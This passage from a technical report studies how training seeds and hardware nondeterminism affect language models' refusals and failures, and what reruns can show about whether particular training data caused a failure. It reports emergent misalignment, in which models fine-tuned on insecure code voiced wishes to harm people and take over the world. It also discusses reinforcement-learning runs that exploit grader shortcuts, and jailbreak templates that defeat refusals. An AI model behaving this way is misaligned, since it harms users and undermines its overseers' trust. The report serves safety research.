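| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.984 | 75.0% |
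| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts. Repeating pretraining with a new seed lowered the correlation between models' failures by 0.173, and also changing the data recipe lowered it by only another 0.032. The three correlations ranked in the same order for every recipe.

Results largely agreed even between models that shared neither a run nor a recipe, because nearly all models refuse some prompts and nearly all fail on others. On the tenth of the prompts where one model failed most, another run of the same recipe failed 93 percent as often. On a subset of the prompts, the researchers also subtracted the features of difficulty that many prompts shared. The correlation between models from the same pretraining run then exceeded the correlation between models from different runs of a recipe by 0.525,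 up from 0.210. The same prompts are therefore mostly hard for different runs, but the runs differ in the details.

These details are specific enough to identify a pretraining run. The researchers took two models from each of the 75 runs and matched each first model to the most similar second model. The match came from the same run every time, and 98 percent of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. When they matched models from a new run to their data recipe, they were right in 24 of 50 cases (48 percent), compared with the 4 percent expected by chance. The data therefore affect which prompts a model fails on, but less than the run does.

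### How often a model fails

The data recipe had a larger effect on the overall non-refusal rate, accounting for 49 percent of the variance between models. The base model within a recipe accounted for 32 percent, and the post-training seed for 19 percent. These shares are imprecise, with 95 percent intervals of 12 to 70 percent for the recipe and 16 to 59 percent for the base model.

One way to find out which of two recipes produces safer models is to train one model on each and compare them. The researchers tested this method on every pair of recipes, using the averages of all six models per recipe as the reference. The single-model comparisons put the recipes in the wrong order 23.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

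The errors are this common because a single model's rate typically differs from its recipe's average by 3.44 points, about as much as the recipes' averages differ from one another. The difference between two single models therefore has a standard error of 4.9 points, so it would have to be nearly 10 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Averaging three base models per recipe reduces the typical error in estimating a recipe's average from 3.44 to 1.99 points.

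Failures also tend to be correlated within a model, as errors on pixelated images were. If failures on the 3,212 prompts were independent, the overall rates would have a standard deviation of at most 0.9 points. The measured standard deviation is almost four times as large.

### Pretraining again from the same seed

In DataDecide, a pretraining seed determines both the initial weights and the data order. Chang and colleagues tested whether it also determines the refusals by pretraining one base model twice more from its original seed. The reruns started from identical weights, but rounding differences in the hardware made them diverge from the original and from each other.

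After post-training, models from separate pretraining runs with the same seed had an average correlation of 0.844. For the same recipe, the average was 0.814 for models from runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models from the same pretraining run. Reusing the seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between 0.814 and 0.985.

Two further runs each combined the initial weights from one seed with the data order from another. Agreement was not detectably higher between runs that shared only their initial weights or only their data order than between runs that shared neither.

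These reruns all used one data recipe, so the small advantage of repeating the seed may not hold with other recipes. Even with this recipe, it did not hold for harmless prompts, where same-seed runs had an average correlation of 0.819, compared with 0.851 for runs with different seeds.

This undermines using the seed to recover what would have happened to the investigator's model without X. If she removes X, restarts from the original seed and finds that a particular failure has disappeared, she can't attribute this to the removal, because the failure might also have disappeared in a same-seed rerun that kept X. Post-training was far more repeatable. Models with the same base model and post-training seed had almost perfectly correlated non-refusal rates, so a same-seed rerun is more informative if X appeared only after pretraining.

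### Limits of the refusal study

The judge made many mistakes, mostly by missing refusals. In a sample of answers from the 150 models, it counted 55 percent as non-refusals, while human annotators counted 30 percent. Such errors could exaggerate the similarity of models from one pretraining run, because the judge is likely to mislabel nearly identical answers in the same way.

To check this, two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models without seeing the judge's labels. By their labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher for models from the same run than for models from different runs, with a 95 percent interval from 0.036 to 0.294. By the judge's labels, the difference was 0.203 for the same answers. The human labels therefore support a gap but leave its size uncertain. There was also a gap in the labels from a second automatic judge.

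All the models came from one family and went through similar post-training. Replacing the safety data in fine-tuning hardly changed the gap on the one recipe where the researchers tried it. They also repeated the comparison with smaller models on that recipe. The correlation between pretraining runs was 0.784 with 150 million weights, 0.770 with 300 million and 0.814 with one billion. These figures show no clear trend that would help predict how the much larger models that companies release behave. Fehlauer and colleagues give some reason to expect closer agreement in larger models, but they studied how models predict ordinary text. Madaan and colleagues had ten models with 7 billion weights but compared only their scores.

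### Average rates and particular responses

This evidence suggests that pretraining has low path dependence for average rates and higher for responses to particular inputs. Apart from the occasional run that goes wrong, repeating the same procedure should produce a model with nearly the same benchmark scores and, in the refusal study, an overall non-refusal rate within a few percentage points. However, the new model will often respond differently to a particular question or prompt.

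A difference of a few percentage points can still decide whether a model passes a test with a fixed limit. Suppose that models trained with X fail to refuse 50 percent of the test prompts on average, and models trained without X fail to refuse 47 percent. Suppose also that individual models are normally distributed around these averages, with the standard deviation of 3.44 points found in the refusal study. If a regulator rejects any model that fails to refuse more than 52 percent of the prompts, it rejects 28 percent of models trained with X and 7 percent of those trained without it. The probability of necessity (PN) is then at least 1 − 7/28, or about 0.75. The investigator can defend the claim that a rejected model trained with X would probably have passed without it, even though most reruns with X would also have passed. But she needs enough runs to establish the two averages.

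Now suppose her complaint is about one prompt that the model reliably fails to refuse, meaning at least nine times in ten. In the refusal study, such a failure was absent from 41 percent of models trained on a different recipe and from 39 percent of models from new runs of the same recipe. Nearly all of the 41 percent therefore reflects the effect of repeating the training, not of changing the data. Some of the models counted as free of the failure may still have failed almost nine times in ten.

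Data could still matter for particular responses, despite the results of this comparison. The 25 recipes were general collections of text, and every model in the main comparison learned refusals from the same post-training examples. Removing documents that directly teach a dangerous answer could change responses to requests for that answer much more than exchanging one general collection for another.

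## Repeated fine-tuning of one base model

Suppose X entered the investigator's model only during post-training, perhaps as a batch of example answers. If the developer kept a checkpoint of the base model, the investigator can start every rerun from the weights her failed model started from. The random effects of pretraining are then the same in every rerun, and only post-training can turn out differently. How much she can learn this way depends on how much the outcome of post-training varies.

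### One hundred copies of one encoder

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's released BERT encoder 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of the encoder and in the order of the training examples. Accuracy on ordinary examples ranged only from 83.6 to 84.8 percent, and two of the resulting models gave the same answer 93.1 percent of the time.

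The researchers then gave all 100 copies the stress test that Sellam and colleagues later used, which consists of pairs of sentences that share most of their words. The table shows percent accuracy on three kinds of pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Example | Lowest | Highest | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
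| "The doctor visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| "The tourist by the manager saw the artists" / "The artists saw the manager" | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| "The student was stopped by the doctor" / "The student stopped the doctor" | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

All the copies failed on the passive sentences in the last row, which suggests a structural failure. On the swapped sentences in the first row, one copy got every pair wrong and another got two-thirds right. Someone who tested only the copy that got every pair wrong could easily have blamed the training data for a weakness that was much milder in other copies trained on the same data.

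McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data about equally well, so the initial weights and the data order decide which one a copy reaches. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined these solutions by mixing the weights of two copies, A and B:

mixed weights = α × (weights of A) + (1 − α) × (weights of B).

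As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixed model changes gradually from B into A. If its loss on ordinary examples stays low all the way, A and B lie in the same basin, meaning a connected region of good solutions. If the loss rises in between, a barrier separates them.

Copies that did well on the stress test were mostly in one basin, and copies that did badly were mostly in another. The copies also differed in strategy. Those in the larger basin were sensitive to sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words.

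Juneja and colleagues also tracked models as they learned to recognize duplicate questions. Some models near the edge of the smaller basin drifted into the larger one, but models near the smaller basin's center became more firmly settled there as training went on. If X appears only late in fine-tuning, removing it may therefore not change a model's strategy.

The results of fine-tuning can also vary on ordinary test data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. The paper estimates that these would be 0.21 and 2.08 points with an unlimited test set. Most of the smaller model's variation therefore came from which examples happened to be in the test set, while most of the larger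 model's variation reflected real differences in quality between runs.

### Harmful answers across seeds

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeatedly fine-tuned two small chatbots, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general question-and-answer datasets with the safety-related questions removed. They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. A further experiment on the Llama model brought the total to 150 checkpoints. They tested the models on 440 requests that a model should refuse and scored harmfulness as the share of requests fulfilled.

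Harmfulness rose substantially for every combination, so the type-level claim that this kind of fine-tuning weakens refusals does not depend on a single seed. The size of the increase was less certain. In the most extreme case, harmfulness after four passes was 73 percent with one seed and 82 percent with another.

Part of that gap probably comes from random sampling, because the models seem to have generated these answers at a temperature of 0.7. With one answer to each of 440 requests, sampling adds a standard deviation of at most about 2 points to each model's rate, and five models with identical underlying rates would typically differ by less than 5 points from lowest to highest. But this was also the widest gap among many comparisons, and the widest gap is usually partly due to chance.

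In a further experiment, the Llama model was fine-tuned on its own answers to the same questions instead of the dataset answers. Its harmfulness ended only slightly above the original level. The counterfactual is clear in this comparison because only the answers change, while the questions and training procedure stay the same. Each version has five seeds. The result supports the claim that the dataset answers, rather than fine-tuning itself, weakened the refusals.

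Other safety studies report seed effects of similar size. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains models on several tasks in turn. The attack success rate had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.5 points across three seeds, which was smaller than the main differences between training methods. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three versions of Qwen3-8B. The largest difference between seeds was 2.3 points for unsafe answers to harmful requests but 8.0 points for refusals of harmless requests on one benchmark. The main effects of changing the data were much larger than either of these differences.

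A few seeds leave more doubt when the effect is smaller. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), researchers continued the pretraining of one model on 500 million tokens of either web text or safety-related text. Both branches then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, with three seeds. During preference tuning, refusals fell by 18.2 points in the web branch and 10.5 in the safety branch, so the safety text prevented 7.7 points of the loss.

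The safety branch kept more of its refusals with all three seeds, which is encouraging, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Its standard deviation was 3.4 points, which with only three seeds gives a 95 percent interval from about −1 to 16 points.

### Three runs of a 35-billion-weight model

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned larger models to reason in Greek. They spent several weeks trying to improve accuracy with new training corpora before checking how much accuracy varied by chance. To check this, they trained one version of Qwen3.6, with about 35 billion weights, three times with different seeds. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The seed set the starting values of some added weights and the order of the training examples.

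| Seed | Overall accuracy (%) | Logic score (%) | Answers without the requested final line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3 |

The standard deviation of overall accuracy is 4.4 points, but with only three runs, its 95 percent interval extends from 2.3 to 27.7. The best and worst runs were 7.7 points apart, more than any effect of data or training recipe that the researchers had measured. The largest of those effects were between 6 and 7 points. A comparison of two single runs includes chance variation from both, so the standard deviation of the difference is √2 × 4.4, or 6.2 points. Even the largest effects were therefore about the size of an ordinary difference between two runs of the same procedure.

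One effect, a 6.9-point difference between training recipes, passed this check. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had estimated it from 15 separately trained models instead of a single pair.

Most of the low run's deficit came from logic questions. If the overall score weights mathematics, commonsense and logic equally, logic accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points between the first two runs. The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. In one case, changing the seed reduced the share of true statements that a model labeled "true" from 84.7 to 17.3 percent, because the model answered "unknown" instead. The researchers consider this a change in how the model tends to answer, not in its ability to reason.

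All three runs reasoned in Greek, and the length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. The researchers consider the length better evidence of stability because the language measure was already at its maximum and had little room to vary.

The unmodified base model did not reason in Greek in any of 1,000 attempts, so it is safe to say that this model would not have reasoned in Greek without fine-tuning. Testing this counterfactual requires no further fine-tuning, because the model without fine-tuning is the base model, which anyone with the weights can test. A claim that one Greek corpus made the model 5 points less accurate than another would need many fine-tuning runs on each corpus.

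### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure computer code and reported that it then expressed a wish to harm people and take over the world in response to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call broad misbehavior that follows from narrow training emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment is a good test of counterfactual claims because the suspected cause is a small, known dataset.

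Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original rate depended heavily on the questions. It was 20 percent on eight questions that the original team had selected for interesting behavior, and 6 percent on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, using tests that included 240 new neutral prompts.

They then studied 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned every model once on insecure code and once on secure code with each of two seeds. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 10. For the five models with a statistically significant effect on at least one seed, the table shows how many points lower the insecure-code version scored than the secure-code version.

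| Model | Billions of weights | Seed 100 | Seed 200 | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 | both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 | both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06 | seed 200 only |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29 | seed 200 only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00 | seed 200 only |

The other seven models showed no significant effect with either seed. (The paper's text gives the number as six, but only seven brings the total to 12.) A researcher who trained Llama-3.1-70B with only one seed would have reported emergent misalignment with one of the two and none with the other.

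However, counting significant results makes the seeds look more different than they were. The difference of 0.99 for Llama-3.1-70B did not count as an effect, while the difference of 1.02 for Qwen3-235B did, because the result depended partly on how noisy each measurement was. Each difference is also between two trained models, so it includes random variation from the training run on secure code.

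Seed 200 had the larger effect in all five models. If the seeds made no systematic difference, one of them would still have the larger effect in all five one time in 16. So this may be a coincidence, or seed 200 may have put the training examples in an order that made misalignment worse in every model.

The seed also affected when misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint at which a model trained on insecure code was not significantly worse than its counterpart. For DeepSeek-V3.1, this was step 8 of 40 with both seeds. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Stopping Qwen3-235B's training at step 24 would therefore have produced a model that passed this test with the first seed but failed it with the second.

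These results strongly support the claim that fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned the two DeepSeek-V3.1 models. They don't establish how often it would do so in further runs. Even if only half of all runs produced the effect, two runs would both show it a quarter of the time.

### Reinforcement learning

The seed comparisons so far concern training on fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, so two runs soon have different training data. Suppose each answer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing a shortcut that the grader would reward, and a run samples 100,000 answers. The chance that the shortcut never appears is 0.99999 to the power of 100,000, or about 37 percent. Such a run can't reinforce the shortcut, while a run that samples it early may end up using it constantly, so failures of this kind could be common in some runs and absent from others.

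There is little direct evidence on how large this variation is in language models. Chang and colleagues found close agreement between post-training seeds, but they stopped before the two reinforcement learning stages in the recipe they followed, so their finding may not extend to those stages.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos used reinforcement learning to correct faults that remained after fine-tuning. The share of answers without the requested final line fell from 24 to 2.5 percent. A control given the same kind of training with random rewards did not improve, which is good evidence that the useful reward caused the improvement.

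The control doesn't show how much the improvement would vary between runs with the real reward. Chance had a large effect on this behavior at the earlier stage, where the share ranged from 3 to 41 percent across three fine-tuning seeds. After reinforcement learning, 98.2 percent of the reasoning was still in Greek.

### Why BERT and the refusal study disagree

In BERT, the fine-tuning seed seemed to matter more than the pretraining seed. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) reports on ten encoders with different pretraining seeds, each fine-tuned five times. According to Chang and colleagues' summary of this work, changing the pretraining seed added less disagreement on the task than changing the fine-tuning seed. Sellam and colleagues' encoders show a similar pattern on sentence pairs with shared words. Two fine-tuned copies of one encoder disagreed on about 12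 percent of the pairs, and copies of different encoders disagreed on about 18 percent, so fine-tuning alone accounted for about two-thirds of the disagreement between different encoders.

In the refusal study, by contrast, changing only the post-training seed left the correlation between models at 0.984.

One possible reason is that the seeds controlled different things. In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, the fine-tuning seed set both the initial weights of a new classifier and the order of the examples. In the refusal study, it set only the order. Yang and Park also varied only the order when they fine-tuned seven of their small pretrained networks 14 times each, and about 90 percent of the variance came from pretraining. The Greek reasoning model, whose accuracy varied widely, started with new random weights. This pattern suggests that new initial weights add variation, but they may not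 be the whole explanation, because data order alone produced as much variation as initial weights in Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers.

BERT's training data may also have constrained the model less than the refusal study's data did. BERT had to learn a new task from examples that seldom penalized ignoring word order. The refusal study trained its models on examples of refusals and then measured refusals. Training on the tested behavior resembles adding the example (1, 0) to the two-weight model's data, which made both runs give the same answer. McCoy and colleagues likewise propose making runs agree by training on more kinds of sentences.

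The studies also measured different things. The correlation in the refusal study excludes differences in models' overall failure rates, and the post-training seed accounted for 19 percent of the variance in those rates. A single model typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.44 points, so the post-training seed alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 2 points. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* reports a range that includes this value.

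The post-training seed can also look more important when the question is narrower, such as which jailbreak works best. Chang and colleagues ranked 91 attack templates (standard wordings for jailbreaks). The most successful template was the same in 67 percent of pairs of models that differed only in the post-training seed, and in 27 percent of pairs from different pretraining runs. Some of the differences came from sampling noise, since each template had only 5 to 24 prompts.

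Model size is a less likely explanation. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* reports that fine-tuning seeds caused more variance in larger encoders, and the larger version of BERT also varied much more in the paraphrase experiment. If this trend continued, the billion-weight models in the refusal study should have been more sensitive to the post-training seed than BERT, but they appear to have been less sensitive.

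The evidence from BERT is also mixed. Sellam and colleagues found that pretraining accounted for most of the variation in gender bias, but they had frozen the encoders and trained only the pronoun systems on top, which limited how much fine-tuning could affect the result.

How much the fine-tuning seed matters can also depend on the base model. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven networks repeatedly, and most gave consistently good or consistently bad results. The seed made much difference only for networks near the boundary between good and bad results. McCoy and colleagues used a single pretrained encoder, which may have been a borderline case for swapped sentences.

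An investigator therefore can't assume that her base model will behave like BERT or like the models in the refusal study. She can find out by fine-tuning it several times with X still included. Kirouane and Petrocheilos recommend doing this before comparing data, because their check overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

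## Reruns with the seed held fixed

The investigator could also try to repeat the failed run exactly, with the same seed, data and code, and check that the failure comes back before removing X. But in the refusal study, pretraining runs with the same seed agreed only slightly more than runs with new seeds, with an average correlation of 0.844 instead of 0.814. The arithmetic still varied between same-seed runs, even though they used the same random numbers.

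### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, which resembles scientific notation and keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. A 32-bit number has about seven. Near 100,000,000, the numbers that this format can represent are 8 apart, so the computer rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000. As a result,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but

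(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

With four numbers, three orders of addition give three different answers:

| Order | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | ((100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000) + 1 | 1 |
| In pairs | (100,000,000 + 1) + (−100,000,000 + 1) | 0 |
| Large numbers first | (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + (1 + 1) | 2 |

Only the last answer is exact. The sums in real training are rarely this extreme, so the order usually affects only the last digits. But developers often use 16-bit numbers to save memory, and in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, even 256 + 1 gives 256.

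A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many threads, small streams of work that run at the same time. Each thread adds up its own numbers, and then the GPU combines the totals in stages. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of threads and the share each one handles determine the order of addition. A programmer who changes these settings for speed therefore also changes the result.

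A program with fixed settings can still vary from run to run if it uses atomic additions. Each thread adds its total to a shared sum as soon as it finishes, so the order of the additions can vary. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's technical report on a large language model, names atomic additions as a common cause of nondeterminism in training.

The software also selects a kernel (a small program that runs on the GPU) based on the GPU model and the size of the calculation. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran seven matrix multiplications on three generations of Nvidia GPUs. With Nvidia's standard library, none of the seven gave identical bits on all three. The differences were at most about five millionths of the size of the output.

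Rounding can also affect the answers a model trains on in reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots the same question alongside different batches of other questions, which can change the order of the arithmetic. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. A small shift can make the sampler choose a different token even with the same random number, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

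### How small differences grow

In one test by Summers and Dinneen, hardware nondeterminism changed the output of a single operation by only 0.003 percent, yet the trained classifiers varied about as much as classifiers trained from different initial weights. Small differences can grow quickly during training. Two classifiers that initially differed slightly in one weight were 0.18 points apart in accuracy after one pass through the data and 10 points apart after three.

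A small language model was also sensitive to a tiny change in a single weight. After that change, pairs of trained models disagreed on 17.7 percent of predictions, compared with 17.4 percent when all sources of randomness varied. The same change altered none of the test predictions of linear models, which have no hidden layers, but adding one hidden layer was enough to make training unstable.

*Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examines how hardware and software affect training across several kinds of GPU, network and dataset. Nondeterminism barely changed overall accuracy, but it affected certain parts of the data much more. Investigators are usually concerned with a failure in one such part, so a stable overall score isn't good evidence that a same-seed rerun would fail in the same way.

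### Disturbing one of two copies

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how the effect of a small disturbance depends on when it occurs. They used deterministic arithmetic and confirmed that two undisturbed copies of a network finished training exactly identical. The experiment had five steps:

1. Start with a network that has random or pretrained weights.
2. Train it until a chosen time t.
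3. Copy it, and change the weights of one copy slightly.
4. Train both copies to the end with identical noise, meaning the same batches in the same order and the same random changes to the images.
5. Measure how different the finished copies are.

Their main measure was the loss barrier, which uses the same kind of weight mixing as Juneja and colleagues' study of BERT. For finished copies A and B,

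barrier = the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of loss(αA + (1 − α)B) − [α × loss(A) + (1 − α) × loss(B)].

If both copies have a loss of 0.1 and the average of their weights has a loss of 1.5, the barrier is at least 1.4. A barrier near zero means the copies are in the same basin.

Kwok and colleagues applied this to ResNet-20, a small image classifier, which they trained for 25,000 updates. Changing a single weight at the start produced a barrier, even though the change was well below the size of ordinary hardware noise. The same small disturbances had much less effect after about 125 updates, or 0.5 percent of the way through training. Halfway through, a disturbance had to be about a tenth as large as the initial weights to produce a barrier.

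Two networks can have a barrier between them and still compute the same function, with their hidden units in a different order. To check for this, the researchers rearranged one copy's units to match the other's as closely as possible. The barriers did not shrink, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions. Using a wider, shallower network and raising the step size more slowly at first each made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the barrier caused by disturbing the network at the start of training.

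### Pretrained networks

Pretrained networks were far more stable. In one test, the researchers pretrained a classifier on one set of images and fine-tuned it on another. Disturbances as large as 1 percent of the initial weights left a barrier of 0.00, even almost at the start of fine-tuning.

The copies still ended with different weights, and were almost as far apart after the smallest disturbance (a distance of 39.4) as after one a thousand times larger (40.4). They stayed in one basin, but Kwok and colleagues note that networks with no barrier between them can still perform differently on individual examples.

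More pretraining sometimes reduced stability. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned one of Sellam and colleagues' encoders from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million updates. On two of the five tasks, the copies that started from the last checkpoint had the largest barriers. Kwok and colleagues suggest the encoder may have overfitted its pretraining text. A language model with one billion weights, fine-tuned on mathematics problems, also became less stable after longer pretraining. In both models, earlier disturbances during fine-tuning had larger effects.

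### Training systems that repeat exactly

Developers can make training deterministic by fixing the order of every addition. This can slow training, because the program can no longer combine results as soon as they are ready and can't always use the fastest kernel.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes kernels for pretraining, post-training and text generation that are meant to give identical bits every time. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. When computing gradients, each part of the GPU keeps its own total, and the program then adds the totals in a fixed order, which avoids atomic additions. When several GPUs send data to one receiver at the same time, the program now sets the order in advance and gives each sender a separate area of memory.

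DeepSeek's kernels are also batch-invariant, so the other text in a batch does not affect the result for a given token. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an earlier set of batch-invariant kernels from Thinking Machines Lab. With these kernels, a model with 8 billion weights gave identical output in 1,000 runs, but text generation took about 61.5 percent longer. Another team later reduced this slowdown to about 34 percent.

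| Source | What becomes repeatable | Reported extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Summers and Dinneen | Training of small image classifiers | about 15% |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Training on several types of GPU | up to 196%, 241% or 746%, depending on the GPU |
| *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* | Text generation with an 8-billion-weight model | about 61.5%, later 34% |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Training and text generation | "minimal performance overhead" |

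An overhead of 746 percent means that training takes almost eight and a half times as long. The overheads in the table are not directly comparable, because the models, tasks and hardware differ, and the last entry is the developer's own assessment. They still suggest that overhead need not prevent a large developer from making its training repeatable. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* likewise calls exact reproducibility a tractable engineering problem.

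Turning on a deterministic setting doesn't always make reruns identical. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that when a language model's calculations were repeated within the same program, the results matched bit for bit at only 30 percent of token positions. The deterministic mode of PyTorch, a widely used software library, did not fix this. The paper traced the problem to one Nvidia routine. With that routine turned off, the results matched at every position, including on other machines of the same kind, and the model ran no slower.

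Yang and colleagues note that PyTorch guarantees repeatable results only for one version of the software on one platform, and that a driver update can change a GPU's arithmetic. A developer who wants to replay a run years later may therefore have to keep the old software and GPUs. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues built kernels that give identical bits on all three generations of GPU they tested, but these kernels cover only some of a model's calculations and are for generating text, not training.

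Exact replay is harder in reinforcement learning when separate programs generate the answers and update the weights. *Detent* (2026) lists several projects that make the two programs compute identical token probabilities. If the programs run at the same time, a replay would also have to reproduce their timing.

### What an exact replay can establish

An exact replay reproduces the failure, so the investigator can study how it developed. She can save checkpoints the developer did not save and find the update after which the model first gives the dangerous answer. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) note that many bugs in training programs appear in only some runs, which makes them hard to fix without a replay. DeepSeek reports that determinism makes it easier to find the numerical causes of sudden jumps in the loss.

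A replay can also verify the developer's records. Suppose an auditor restarts training from one checkpoint with the recorded data, code and settings, and reproduces the next checkpoint bit for bit. The records are then sufficient to produce those weights. If the developer had trained on an extra document and left it out of the records, the replay would almost certainly have ended with different weights. The auditor can check one stretch of training this way without repeating the whole run.

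A mismatch is harder to interpret. The records might be incomplete, the driver might have changed, or a hardware fault might have flipped a bit during the original run. Xu and colleagues mention such faults, which rerunning the program would not reproduce. Small differences in the input can also cause a mismatch. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues found that one chatbot's standard instructions included the current date, so tests that ran past midnight gave different answers, which could easily be mistaken for a hardware effect.

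### What changes when X is removed

One problem in the refusal study was that a failure might have disappeared even in a same-seed rerun that kept X. Exact replay solves this problem because keeping X always reproduces the failure. If the investigator deletes X and the failure disappears, she knows that the deletion made the difference.

A researcher who deletes X and reruns training with the same seed has tested only one of several ways of deleting X, and nothing in the original run favors that way over the others. From the first update that X affected, the rerun also has different weights from the original. If training is sensitive to small changes at that point, her result is one sample from many similar runs that she could equally have chosen.

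She can measure this sensitivity by making harmless changes in the same place. Suppose she restarts from the last checkpoint before X and gets these results:

| Change to the data | Replays | Replays that still fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Remove a different harmless batch of the same size each time | 100 | 60 |
| Remove X in a slightly different way each time | 100 | 30 |

Here, 70 percent of the replays without X pass, but so do 40 percent of those without a harmless batch. A single passing replay without X would therefore be weak evidence that X contributed to the failure. The drop from 60 failures to 30 is much stronger evidence. If every replay without a harmless batch had failed and every replay without X had passed, she could say with confidence that this model would have passed without X.

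### Early and late changes

If training becomes more stable over time, claims about late changes should be definitely true or false more often than claims about early ones. Every reasonable way of removing a late change would lead to similar models, so it would matter less which one the investigator chose.

Kwok and colleagues' results with image classifiers support this idea. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* reports a similar pattern for short training runs. Changing one weight at the start made the finished network disagree with an undisturbed one on 7.0 to 7.5 percent of predictions, and later changes caused less disagreement. In a personal blog post, *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas (2026) describes seven more training runs of a small language model. The initial weights affected the loss much more than later randomness did, but the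 sample is small and the results don't cover particular failures. The close agreement between repeated post-training runs in the refusal study also fits the pattern.

Summers and Dinneen found less favorable results when they trained classifiers identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and then let the randomness differ between runs. The finished models' accuracies varied almost as much as if the randomness had differed from the start, and the variation fell only gradually as the runs were kept identical for longer. By Kwok and colleagues' measure, however, a network that far into training should already resist small disturbances.

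Summers and Dinneen allowed new noise at every later update, while Kwok and colleagues disturbed the weights only once. But earlier studies Kwok and colleagues cite also found that barriers disappear after an early period, even when the noise continues. The choice of measure therefore probably matters more than this difference in noise. Two copies can be in the same basin and still classify some images differently, so a late change may leave a model's general strategy intact but alter the one answer the investigator cares about.

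It can also be unclear what counts as late. Fine-tuning comes late in training, but it may add new parts with random weights, as it did for McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT. The encoder that became less stable with more pretraining is another reason not to rely on timing alone.

Some questions about early changes still have definite answers, such as what adding the example (1, 0) to the two-weight model's data would do. If X contains all the text in some language, a model trained without X will not learn to write that language, whatever its seed. In these cases, the effect of the change is much larger than the variation between runs.

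If X is scattered through the pretraining data, the investigator can't avoid the unstable period by starting from a late checkpoint. She would have to repeat almost all of pretraining for each version she wanted to test.

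## Estimating the effect of training data without retraining

In data attribution, researchers estimate by calculation how a model's behavior would change if the developer removed given training examples. This could spare the investigator from repeating pretraining for every suspected source. The influence of an example is the change in a measured behavior when the developer removes that example:

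influence = behavior without the example − behavior with the example.

The behavior has to be measured as a number. For a dangerous answer, the investigator could use the model's loss on that answer, which is higher when the model is less likely to give it. A positive influence then means that removing the example makes the dangerous answer less likely.

The direct way to measure a training example's influence is leave-one-out retraining, in which a researcher removes the example, trains again and compares the two models. Doing this for every document in a corpus of a million takes a million extra training runs, and more if any are repeated with new seeds.

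### Influence functions

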